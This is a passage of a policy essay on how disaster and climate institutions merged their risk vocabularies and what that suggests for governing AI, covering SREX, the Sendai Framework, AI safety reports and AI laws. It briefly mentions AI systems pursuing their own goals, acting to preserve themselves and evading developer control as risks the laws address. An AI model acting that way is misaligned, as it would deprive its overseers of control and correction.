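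A similar gap appeared in the plans that the poorest countries wrote for urgent adaptation. Of the 38 countries that had submitted one, 24 asked for projects on disaster management or early warning. Only seven of the 24 included training or preparedness, and the rest asked for warning systems or engineering works. Birkmann and colleagues concluded that governments needed to know more about what disaster specialists could offer. Governments may also have asked for what they thought donors would pay for.

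### A report written by both fields

The request for a joint assessment came partly from the disaster risk reduction field. In September 2008, Norway and the secretariat of the UN's disaster reduction strategy submitted a *Proposal for an IPCC special report* on managing the risk of extreme events. A planning meeting was held in Oslo in March 2009. One of its main aims, according to the IPCC's *SREX Oslo Proceedings*, was to get climate researchers and disaster specialists working together. The IPCC agreed to the report a month later.

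The result was the IPCC's *Managing the Risks of Extreme Events and Disasters* (SREX, 2012). The IPCC's working groups on physical climate science and on impacts and adaptation ran it jointly. Its preface describes the disaster specialists who joined them as "a community mostly new to the IPCC". By the IPCC's count, 220 authors from 62 countries addressed more than 18,000 review comments. UNDRR reported that member governments approved the summary in Kampala in November 2011. Their approval gave the definitions more authority than an academic glossary would have had.

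The table compares the older definitions, as Birkmann and colleagues collected them, with those in SREX.

| Term | UN disaster secretariat, 2004 | IPCC, 2007 | SREX, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a community more susceptible to a hazard | Susceptibility to climate change, which depends partly on the size and speed of the change | The propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected |
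| Exposure | Sometimes a separate factor, often the physical side of vulnerability | Part of vulnerability | The presence of people, livelihoods or assets in places that could suffer harm |
| Risk | Hazard multiplied by vulnerability | The size of an impact combined with its probability | For disasters, the likelihood of severe disruption when hazardous events meet vulnerable conditions |
| Mitigation | Limiting the damage from hazards | Cutting emissions or increasing sinks | Two separate entries, one for each meaning |

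SREX removed the size of the climate change from the climate field's definition of vulnerability, leaving a meaning close to the one disaster specialists already used. Both fields kept their own meanings of mitigation, and the glossary labels each one, much as Birkmann and colleagues had recommended. The fields needed a single meaning of vulnerability because they were assessing the same places, but they could keep two meanings of mitigation as long as readers knew which one applied.

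SREX also gave disaster risk management and adaptation a common purpose. According to the IPCC, both focus on reducing exposure and vulnerability and increasing resilience to climate extremes. This agreement covered only part of each field. SREX dealt with weather and climate, so it left out earthquakes, and it barely covered slow changes that didn't affect extremes.

In its next full assessment, whose volume on impacts appeared in 2014, the IPCC extended the scheme to climate risk in general. It described risk as the result of interactions among hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and widened "hazard" to include trends, such as slow sea level rise, as well as events. In the following assessment, completed in 2022 and 2023, it kept the three factors and added that responses to climate change can also create risks, as when a sea wall encourages people to build behind it.

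### Who adopted the new definitions

SREX's scheme has proved durable, outlasting the collaboration that produced it by more than a decade. The evidence on practice is more mixed.

The change reached practitioners in German development aid with a delay. In 2014 the aid agency GIZ and its partners published a handbook on assessing vulnerability that still used the IPCC's 2007 scheme. In 2017 they issued a supplement explaining how to convert the method to the new one. Researchers were also slow to adopt it. *Has the IPCC's revised vulnerability concept been well adopted?* (Estoque et al., 2023) reviewed assessments of climate vulnerability and found that the older concept was still in common use.

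Ministries can adopt the SREX definitions of risk without changing how they work or sharing budgets and maps. The OECD found that Ghana, Peru and the Philippines all kept separate bodies for disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation after SREX. Nobody appears to have shown that places that adopted the SREX terms suffered smaller losses.

### What the formula can do

In its simplest form, the common scheme is a multiplication:

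risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Suppose a river has a 2 percent chance each year of flooding a plain where 10,000 people live, and a flood harms 5 percent of them. The expected number of people harmed is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.05, or 10 a year. If climate change doubles the chance of a flood to 4 percent, the number rises to 20. If stronger houses and earlier warnings then halve the share of people harmed, to 2.5 percent, it returns to 10.

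This calculation is the best argument for integration, because climate scientists can estimate how the first number will change, planners can influence the second, and disaster managers know most about the third. It also shows that a town can fully offset an increase in the hazard without waiting for the world to cut its emissions. The town can just as easily add to its own risk. If the population of the plain grew by half, the expected number of victims would rise to 15.

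The average is 10 victims a year in both cases, but the floods are different. In the original case, the plain floods about once in 50 years, with 500 victims. After both changes, it floods about once in 25 years, with 250 victims. A hospital with 300 beds could cope with 250 victims but not with 500. The average also doesn't show who the victims are, and the 5 percent could all come from one poor district.

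The three factors are also not independent. Climate change can make floods deeper as well as more frequent, and a deeper flood reaches more people and destroys houses that would have survived a shallow one. In *Determinants of Risk: Exposure and Vulnerability*, Schipper and her co-authors found that vulnerability matters more as events become less extreme. In the rarest and most intense events, the strength of the event and the number of people in its path explain more of the loss. Halving vulnerability may therefore be feasible for an ordinary flood but close to impossible for the worst one.

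Multiplication is even less useful when nobody knows the probability. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review for UN and scientific bodies by Sundaram and Mani of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives an example. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that a volcanic eruption causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Mani argued that the risk of an eruption able to threaten civilisation was as high as 1 in 6, and that low estimates like Ord's lead funders to neglect volcanoes.

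The two figures measure different things. The higher one is roughly the chance of a very large eruption, which is a hazard. Ord's is the chance that humanity loses its long-term future as a result, which is a risk. Both could be right if about one such eruption in 1,700 led to that outcome. Putting the figures into the formula does not settle the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is largely about vulnerability, meaning how well food supplies and governments would hold up under several years of reduced sunlight.

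The last difficulty is that some losses rule out recovery. A yearly chance of one in a million that all 8 billion people die gives the same expected loss, 8,000 deaths a year, as a hazard that kills 8,000 people every year. Few people regard the two as equal, because survivors of the smaller loss can rebuild and learn from it, while extinction leaves no survivors. How much extra weight the irreversible loss deserves is a question of values, so the formula has no term for it. The two AI communities are divided partly over this question.

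### The same terms applied to AI

The formula fits present harms well. Suppose a government uses software to check 100,000 benefit claims a year for fraud. The software wrongly flags 2 percent of the claimants, and half of those people lose their income because they can't get the decision corrected. That makes 1,000 victims a year. A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people. Free legal help that halved the share of them who lose their income would reduce the number of victims to 500, and so would checking only half as many claims.

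Catastrophic risks can also be divided into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a pandemic that someone designs with the help of AI, the hazard is the chance that such a person succeeds, nearly everyone is exposed, and vulnerability depends on how fast health services detect the disease and produce a vaccine. The hazard is unknown, but researchers can still ask which measures would reduce exposure and vulnerability. The case for many of those measures does not depend on any particular forecast about AI.

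The scheme fits AI imperfectly for two reasons. First, disaster managers concentrate on vulnerability because they can do little to stop an earthquake, whereas a company can decide not to build or release an AI system. A framework that directed all effort towards making people more resilient would place too little responsibility on those who create the hazard. Second, some AI hazards, unlike floods, involve an opponent who looks for weak points. A fraudster does this, and an AI system that pursued its own goals against human wishes might too. Protecting one point may simply move the attack to another, which a formula with fixed factors cannot represent.

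The AI communities also use the same word to mean different things. In computer security, a "vulnerability" is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, while people who work on discrimination use the word for the circumstances of those who suffer harm. An evaluator could correctly report that a model has few vulnerabilities in the security sense without having learned anything about the circumstances of the people it might harm.

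### Disaster institutions take up existential risk

UN disaster bodies have already tried to bring AI into their framework. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) covers biotechnology and AI, and its main legal point is that both existential risk and technological hazards fall within the Sendai Framework, the UN's current disaster agreement. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that works to reduce global catastrophic risks, wrote the study at UNDRR's request and proposed 30 strategies for governing the two technologies.

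The institute reports that the UN's midterm review of the Sendai Framework refers to the study several times. The institute also analysed all the national reports submitted to that review and found that almost none of them mentioned technological risk. Governments had accepted a definition of disaster broad enough to include technology, but their disaster agencies still dealt mainly with natural hazards.

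Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for UNDRR and the International Science Council, an organisation of scientific bodies, went further into the detail. The two organisations had earlier drawn up a list of 302 hazards. The note's authors asked experts which of these could grow into a global catastrophe, meaning the loss of at least 10 percent of the world's population or a change in humanity's future course from which it could still recover. They used 254 responses and selected the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most:

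- volcanic gases;
- pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, other radiation, infrastructure failure and attacks on internet-connected devices;
- war between states and the environmental damage that war causes.

The original list omitted both AI and climate change. Respondents pointed this out, and the note treats both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. Its discussion of AI covers biased systems, false information, autonomous weapons and machines that might act to preserve themselves. It therefore addresses the concerns of both AI communities together, which few AI papers do.

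The survey is better evidence for the omission than for the ranking. Each hazard's score was the share of respondents who thought it could escalate, which is weak evidence of how likely escalation is. This may be why algal blooms appear alongside nuclear winter. Hazards needed at least five answers to qualify. War between states scored 100 percent on 26 answers, and flash floods scored 49 percent on 77.

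Stauffer and colleagues also claim that preparing for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to all disasters, including the most common ones. This is true of some preparations, such as stronger health services, but not all. For example, Sundaram and Mani describe how space agencies deflected an asteroid in a 2022 test, but deflecting asteroids does not protect people who live on flood plains.

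UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review to inform the briefing note, but the review came out two years after the note. It applies disaster thinking to the study of extinction. According to the review, early writers on extinction tended to start from a hazard and follow a simple chain, such as nuclear war putting soot in the atmosphere and the soot causing famine. Later writers borrowed the risk equation. In 2018, Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues proposed that a risk can become existential through either an extreme hazard or an extreme vulnerability, so an ordinary shock could be fatal to a fragile enough civilisation. Mani and others applied the idea to volcanoes and found that moderate eruptions could do worldwide damage if they struck places where shipping lanes and submarine cables converge.

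The review also found that 64.8 percent of the publications it counted on existential or global catastrophic risk had authors in the United States or Britain, while 1.1 percent had authors in Africa. Disaster specialists who have spent decades learning to consult the people at risk may reasonably hesitate to adopt the priorities of such a geographically narrow field.

All three documents also come from the same small group. Simon Institute staff wrote the first and helped write the second, and the institute paid for the second's survey and literature review. Sundaram and Mani co-wrote the second and wrote the third. The group got its subject into UN publications within about a year, which shows how effective such intermediaries can be but is weak evidence of wider interest among disaster agencies. The lack of mentions in the national reports suggests there was little interest.

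### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study that sorted AI papers into four modes, describes how AI could make society fragile enough for a modest shock to become a disaster. She calls the usual picture of AI existential risk "decisive", meaning that a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends human control. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms from AI build up and reinforce one another. Manipulation and surveillance erode trust, automation unsettles the economy, and cyberattacks become routine. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

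In terms of the formula, harms in one year raise vulnerability in the next. Suppose each flood on the plain left people poorer, so that the share harmed rose from 5 percent in one flood to 6 percent in the next and 7.2 percent in the one after. Anyone who kept multiplying by 5 percent would underestimate the danger more with each flood. Kasirzadeh offers the hypothesis partly to reconcile the two communities.

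Disaster research supports the mechanism on a small scale. Schipper and her co-authors concluded that recurring small and medium disasters can substantially reduce a community's capacity to prepare for later ones. The idea of a slow catastrophe also appears in catastrophic-risk work. In 2002, Nick Bostrom's list of ways humanity could lose its future included "whimpers", in which the things people value gradually disappear.

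The impoverishment of a district is, however, far less severe than the permanent collapse of civilisation. Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death among the few global catastrophes, and the societies it struck recovered. Damage can also reduce vulnerability by provoking reform, as it did in Colombia after Armero, and Birkmann and colleagues urge governments to treat the period after a disaster as an opportunity for change. The hypothesis holds only if harms weaken institutions faster than people repair them, and nobody has measured whether AI harms do.

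People in each AI community also have reasons to resist the accumulative hypothesis. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control can reply that restoring trust in the news would not stop a system with dangerous goals, so work on the accumulative route must not crowd out technical work. Someone who works on discrimination may dislike the suggestion that it matters because it could contribute to the end of civilisation. A person who wrongly loses a job or a benefit suffers an injustice whether or not anything larger follows. The hypothesis gives the communities a reason to cooperate on harms that plausibly weaken institutions, such as mass fraud and political manipulation, but much less reason to cooperate on harms that fall on a few people and spread no further.

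### Two scientific assessments of AI

AI now has two international bodies that partly resemble the IPCC. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

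| | SREX | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 220 specialists from climate and disaster work | About 100 experts in each edition, under one chair | 40 members who serve in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | Requested it and approved the summary | Nominated an advisory panel, with no power over the text | The General Assembly sets the mandate and appoints the members |
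| Scope | Climate extremes and disasters | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military |
| Present harms | Central, since floods and storms already happen | Broad in 2025, narrower in 2026 | Within the mandate |

The 2025 edition of the safety report covered much of what both communities care about, with sections on biological weapons and loss of control as well as bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The 2026 edition focused on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the separate sections on the last five subjects. It still covered other present harms, including fraud, sexual images made without consent, and effects on jobs and personal autonomy. The narrower scope makes the report less useful for bringing the two communities together, since researchers on discrimination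 have less reason to write for it or cite it. It also allows more depth, and is not evidence that bias was considered unimportant.

The report defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is close to the definition the IPCC used in 2007, before SREX. Exposure and vulnerability can affect both probability and severity, but the definition doesn't mention them, so it doesn't lead writers to consider who is exposed to a harm or why some people suffer more. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this with a section on building society's resilience.

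The UN panel's mandate is broader and should suit present-harm researchers better, particularly those from countries that had little part in the Bletchley process. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, a standard the IPCC also uses. It is more limited on catastrophic risk. Its mandate excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, which some researchers rank among the most likely routes to disaster. Its forty members must also cover topics ranging from farming to loss of control, so few of them can be specialists in any one dispute.

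Neither body has done what SREX did. SREX brought in a community largely absent from the IPCC, at the request of an organisation that represented it, and people from both sides wrote the definitions. Its subject was one on which each side already had evidence that the other lacked. The AI Safety Report has contributors who work on present harms and others who work on catastrophic risk, but it has not set out to reconcile their terms, and the General Assembly did not give the UN panel that task. A closer equivalent would be a special report on a single shared problem, such as AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks. Researchers on present harms would contribute records of who has suffered and why, and researchers on catastrophic risk, tests of what the next systems will be able to do.

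## International agreements and AI laws that run in parallel

SREX gave disaster and climate specialists a common vocabulary, but governments continued to negotiate, meet and report under two separate sets of international agreements. Since 2010, diplomats have tried to connect the two sets by adding clauses to each that refer to the other. Lawmakers now face a similar choice between separate laws for present and catastrophic AI harm and one law for both.

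### Three disaster plans and a climate treaty

Each of the three global agreements on disaster risk reduction is named after the part of Japan where governments adopted it. The Yokohama Strategy of 1994 urged countries to build prevention, preparedness and early warning into national policy. A second conference, the World Conference on Disaster Reduction, met in Kobe in January 2005, about three weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Delegates received the United Nations' *Review of the Yokohama Strategy and Plan of Action* (2004) and adopted the *Hyogo Framework for Action 2005-2015* (2005), which set five priorities but no numerical targets. According to UN CC:Learn, a UN training programme on climate change, 168 countries adopted the framework.

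The Sendai Framework followed in March 2015. Governments had been negotiating since July 2014, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015*. They set seven global targets for 2030, including a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. Some participants had called for a legally binding agreement, but governments kept it voluntary.

The climate track began with a treaty, the UNFCCC of 1992, and took up adaptation late. Wen and colleagues date this shift to the treaty's annual conference in 2004 and a 2007 agreement in Bali that gave adaptation the same emphasis as cutting emissions. In Cancun in 2010, governments set up an Adaptation Committee and a process for the poorest countries to write national adaptation plans. The 2015 Paris Agreement established a global goal on adaptation.

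| Agreement | Legal force | National contact point | Reporting | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokohama Strategy, 1994 | Voluntary | National committee for the UN's disaster reduction decade | No common system | Secretariat of the decade |
| Hyogo Framework, 2005 | Voluntary | Disaster focal point or national platform | Voluntary self-assessments | UN disaster secretariat, founded in 1999 |
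| Sendai Framework, 2015 | Voluntary | Sendai focal point, usually in the disaster agency | Voluntary, against 38 common indicators | The same body, called UNDRR since 2019 |
| UNFCCC, 1992 | Binding treaty | Climate focal point, often in the environment or foreign ministry | Compulsory national communications | UNFCCC secretariat |
| Cancun Adaptation Framework, 2010 | Decision under the treaty, worded mostly as invitations | The same climate focal point | Existing treaty channels | UNFCCC secretariat |
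| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Binding treaty | The same climate focal point | Compulsory on emissions, recommended on adaptation | UNFCCC secretariat |

*From Risk to Resilience* (Majlingova and Kádár, 2025), a review of work that joins the two fields, says that Article 7 of the Paris Agreement places adaptation on a par with cutting emissions. This is true of the article's aims but less true of its duties. Under the agreement, each country "shall" prepare successive plans for its emissions and report on its progress. It "should" report on adaptation, and it has to plan for adaptation only "as appropriate". On adaptation, which both tracks cover, the binding treaty is therefore not much stricter than the voluntary framework.

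### What legal force changes

The treaty's legal force has mattered more for money and status. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide climate finance, including for adaptation, but Sendai obliges nobody to pay. A government that wants help paying for a flood barrier therefore has a reason to call it adaptation, even if its disaster agency will build it. Climate negotiators also meet every year, usually with ministers present, while the main disaster forum, the Global Platform, meets every two or three years.

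The difference in legal force also limited what diplomats would write about climate in the disaster agreement. They finished the Sendai Framework nine months before the Paris conference, and few governments wanted a voluntary text to settle points they were still negotiating in a binding one. The framework names climate change as a driver of disaster risk, but a footnote leaves climate issues within the mandate of the UNFCCC.

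However, the binding climate agreements have not been more precise than the voluntary Sendai Framework. Countries report on Sendai through an online monitor with 38 indicators, as PreventionWeb's *Key international agreements* describes. Climate negotiators did not adopt indicators for adaptation until November 2025, ten years after the Paris Agreement. Under their decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), countries may choose whether to use the indicators. The indicators may not be used to compare countries or as a condition for funding, and they create no financial commitment or liability.

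The treaty's finance duties probably explain much of this caution. When some countries owe money to others, any number can become evidence of who owes how much, so negotiators on both sides are careful about it. Sendai's numbers have no such consequences, so countries can agree on them more easily, though they can also ignore them more easily.

### The clauses that link the two tracks

The first important link between the climate and disaster agreements is one item in a list of nine in the UNFCCC's Cancun text. The item invites countries to improve "climate change related disaster risk reduction strategies", taking the Hyogo Framework into account "where appropriate". UN CC:Learn later wrote that the text urged governments to consider Hyogo, but the text only invites them to.

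A less noticed paragraph, which requests that developed countries provide finance, technology and training for everything on the list, may have mattered more. It made disaster work a recognised form of adaptation that donors could support with climate money, although the phrase "climate change related" excludes earthquakes. It is hard to show that the clause changed what governments did, because most of the urgent adaptation plans that Birkmann and colleagues had reviewed a year earlier already included requests for such projects.

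An early draft of the Sendai Framework in WCDRR's *Development of the Post-2015 Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* records a consensus that the new agreements on disasters, climate and development, though different in nature, should be coherent, reinforce one another and include adequate cross-references. But the articles of the Paris Agreement never mention Sendai, and governments welcomed it only in the preamble to the decision that adopted the agreement. Article 8 does cover some of the same subjects as disaster risk reduction, listing early warning, emergency preparedness and risk insurance as areas for cooperation.

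*Climate change and the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2015) criticises Sendai's climate passages for putting too much emphasis on climate change as a single driver of risk, and for a caution about working across sectors that entrenches artificial divisions between the fields. The two criticisms are compatible, because a framework can mention climate often and still give a disaster agency no reason to work with the climate ministry.

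#### Shared indicators

The Belém Adaptation Indicators, 59 measures that climate negotiators adopted in 2025, are a more practical link because several of them copy Sendai's. One is the number of people per 100,000 covered by early warning information through local governments or national channels. Another is the percentage of people at risk whom authorities evacuate after a warning. Sendai's monitor has had nearly identical indicators since its early years, so a country with a good disaster database could use it to report on both.

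The agreements differ even where their wording matches. Suppose a country of 10 million people loses 300 to floods and 500 to an earthquake in one year. It would report 8 deaths per 100,000 people under Sendai but 3 under the Belém indicators, because these count only climate-related hazards. The deadlines also differ. Governments agreed in the climate talks that every country should have a multi-hazard early warning system by 2027, while the Sendai target is to increase access to such systems substantially by 2030.

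According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested that the chair had passed the decision to adopt the indicators while they were trying to object, and that the final list discarded two years of expert work. *COP 30 Outcome*, from the Canadian policy institute IISD, judged that the conference had failed to deliver a coherent result on indicators. Countries are now testing the indicators over two years, so it is too early to say whether anyone will measure or do anything differently.

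#### The Warsaw mechanism and the Santiago Network

Climate negotiators use "loss and damage" to mean harm from climate change that people did not or could not prevent. At Cancun, governments started a work programme on it that included risk management and insurance, both familiar to disaster specialists. In 2013 they turned the programme into the Warsaw International Mechanism, whose executive committee mostly gathers knowledge and coordinates other bodies. Governments completed the mechanism's third review at the 2025 climate conference, according to C2ES, a US climate policy institute.

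The Santiago Network, which governments created in 2019, connects developing countries with organisations that can give them technical help. In 2023 governments chose UNDRR, the UN's disaster agency, and the UN Office for Project Services to host its secretariat jointly. UNDRR therefore helps to run a service set up under the climate treaty, and its staff need expertise in both disasters and climate change.

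Of all the links between the tracks, this one is the most likely to have changed practice, because it gave a body from the other field a task, a budget and staff. It has also lasted beyond a single project. There is no evidence yet on whether it protects people, since advice to a ministry may not make a town safer. The fund that pays for losses is a separate body with its own board.

### What reviewers found in 2023 and 2026

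In May 2023 governments met at the UN General Assembly for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework. UN figures showed that the average death rate from disasters had fallen from 1.77 per 100,000 people in 2005–2014 to 0.84 in 2012–2021, while the number of people affected had risen sharply. The death rate fell partly because the earlier decade included Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008 and the Haiti earthquake in 2010, so the fall cannot be credited wholly to Sendai, and still less to its links with the climate track. In their political declaration, governments said that progress had been too slow and called again for disaster, climate and development policy to be coherent.

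The declaration also praised the role of science. Gill (2026), in *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework*, found that the institutions meant to support that role had weakened. The web page of UNDRR's global scientific advisory group still listed its members from 2017–2018, and the group had no visible presence at the June 2025 Global Platform in Geneva, which drew more than 3,600 people. Gill notes that websites may not capture everything a group does. Even so, the contrast with climate negotiators, who can draw on the IPCC, is large and gives disaster officials a practical reason to want more joint assessments like SREX.

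After attending the climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, Hawkins and Fearnley compared two UN work programmes in *Unifying climate and disaster risk management*. One was UNDRR's programme for 2026–2027, and the other was the Nairobi Work Programme, which has gathered knowledge on adaptation for the UNFCCC since 2005. The UNDRR document mentions climate 63 times, and the two programmes share many themes. They conclude that UN bodies often duplicate one another's work.

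Hawkins and Fearnley's comparison is better evidence of overlap than of waste. They do not count duplicated projects or estimate their cost, and two programmes can both work on early warning without doing the same task twice. It still matters that two offices with such similar agendas need outside academics to map the overlap more than 20 years after the Nairobi programme began. The problem remains even though UNDRR published guidance on aligning the two fields in 2021 and a stakeholder group that works with the agency prepares position papers for the climate talks to help avoid duplication.

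Hawkins and Fearnley propose closer work with academics, a shared knowledge platform, common indicators and regional networks of officials from both fields. The indicators look most promising because governments must compile the data anyway. A new platform could easily become a third source to check alongside the existing two.

### The two tracks after the 2026 climate talks

Hawkins and Fearnley saw encouraging cooperation in Bonn, but Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* reports that countries at the same meeting failed to agree on funding for adaptation. In November the annual climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days over. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed overall pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Governments also did not decide on a proposed adaptation finance target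 of 120 billion dollars.

This dispute affected early warning. *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the second week, ministers asked what the overall decision could include to speed up adaptation, and named early warning systems as one subject. The decision then collapsed over fossil fuels. Warning people about a cyclone is among the least controversial things a government can do, but under the climate treaty it is on the same agenda as the most controversial subjects in climate policy. Disaster officials who want closer ties to the treaty have to accept this drawback.

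Technical work at COP31 fared better than the final pact, which deadlocked. Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, and approved a task force to improve the Belém indicators. UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), a draft from three days before the conference ended, would have the task force write a guide to each of the 59 indicators. It would also invite international organisations to submit their methods by March 2027. If the adopted text keeps that invitation, UNDRR can offer the methods it already uses for Sendai.

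In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), dates the UNFCCC withdrawal to 27 February 2026, with effect a year later. No other country has announced that it is leaving the treaty, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

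Leaving a treaty takes written notice and a year's wait. A government can abandon a voluntary framework like Sendai by ceasing to report, which makes it easier to neglect but also easier to return to. US disaster agencies could keep sharing data under Sendai without the US having to rejoin.

The Sendai Framework expires in 2030, and governments have yet to settle what follows. Negotiating it took about three years, which suggests that serious work on a successor must start by about 2027. Climate negotiators plan to review the Belém indicators in 2029, after a worldwide assessment of climate progress, so the two fields could revise their measures together. They could, for example, agree on one early warning deadline, though no one has committed to this yet.

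### Separate AI laws in the American states

California and Colorado have each passed a law that addresses the concerns of one of the two AI communities. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a highly capable model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

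In California, companies that train the most computationally expensive models and earn more than 500 million dollars a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles earthquakes and wildfires. This makes disaster officials the state's contact point for catastrophic AI risk, although they had little experience of AI. They cannot seek penalties, but the attorney general can.

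Colorado's 2024 law addresses algorithmic discrimination by systems that play a substantial part in important decisions such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. As passed, it required the businesses that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's effects and let people appeal decisions. Businesses and the governor objected to the burden. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and left the dispute over its content for the next session, so companies may never face these duties in their original form.

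The two laws have probably fared differently because of who has to comply. SB 53 applies to a small number of rich developers, most of which already published safety plans, while Colorado's act would apply to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords. A law on present harm has to cover the organizations where the harm occurs, so it draws more opposition.

Neither law connects its enforcement to the other kind of harm. In California, a rejected applicant who suspects that a hiring program is biased can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, which enforces rules on automated hiring tools that took effect in October 2025. The department does not receive the incident reports that go to the emergency office, and the emergency office does not see bias complaints, though both might be looking at products built on the same model.

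The laws do have a common opponent in President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's. Earlier that year, groups concerned with children, civil rights and catastrophic risk had all opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI regulation for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The groups could defend the states' right to pass AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should cover.

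### Combined instruments in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers both present and catastrophic AI risk in one law. It sets duties for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or assesses creditworthiness. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

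On paper, the definitions cover the concerns of both communities. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety. A "serious incident" can be a death, a major disruption of infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply has a narrower emphasis. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although developers also need to consider other risks, including risks to rights.

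Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. A company that makes a hiring tool reports a serious incident to the national authority, while the developer of a systemic-risk model reports to the AI Office. The duties on general-purpose models also began first, in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for most uses.

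Unlike the Sendai Framework and the Paris Agreement, the EU AI Act has a procedure for one regulator to use another's powers. If a national authority suspects that a hiring tool discriminates but cannot finish its investigation because the cause lies inside another company's general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to demand the information from the model's developer. If the same company makes both the model and the tool, the AI Office can supervise the tool as well. These procedures could produce joint enforcement, but only after both sets of duties apply and both offices have enough staff. For now, the two sets of duties operate mostly separately.

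In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, assess risks by their severity and probability, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. This wording would cover a severe catastrophe, though the convention does not single out catastrophic risk and excludes national defence.

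Like the adaptation articles of the Paris Agreement, the convention is binding but flexible. Each party may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks they pose by other means. The parties report to a conference of their own representatives, which cannot fine anyone. Joint enforcement would depend on what each country did at home. A country might achieve it by making one regulator responsible for the whole convention, but dividing the duties among ministries would keep work on present and catastrophic risks separate.

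The legal positions in AI are also the reverse of those in disaster and climate work. Climate work, which looks further ahead than disaster work, has the binding treaty. In AI, the binding treaty is based on human rights, the usual language of present-harm work, while governments' main international statements on catastrophic risk, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, are voluntary. Catastrophic-risk advocates may therefore end up asking for references in another field's treaty, as disaster officials did at Sendai.

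### One consumer protection law for both kinds of harm

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closer to joint enforcement without any AI law. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology they involve. In 2023 it used this power against a present harm when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

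In 2026 the FTC used the same power to investigate developers of the most advanced models. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so one investigation could cover concerns of people working on present risks and of those working on catastrophic ones.

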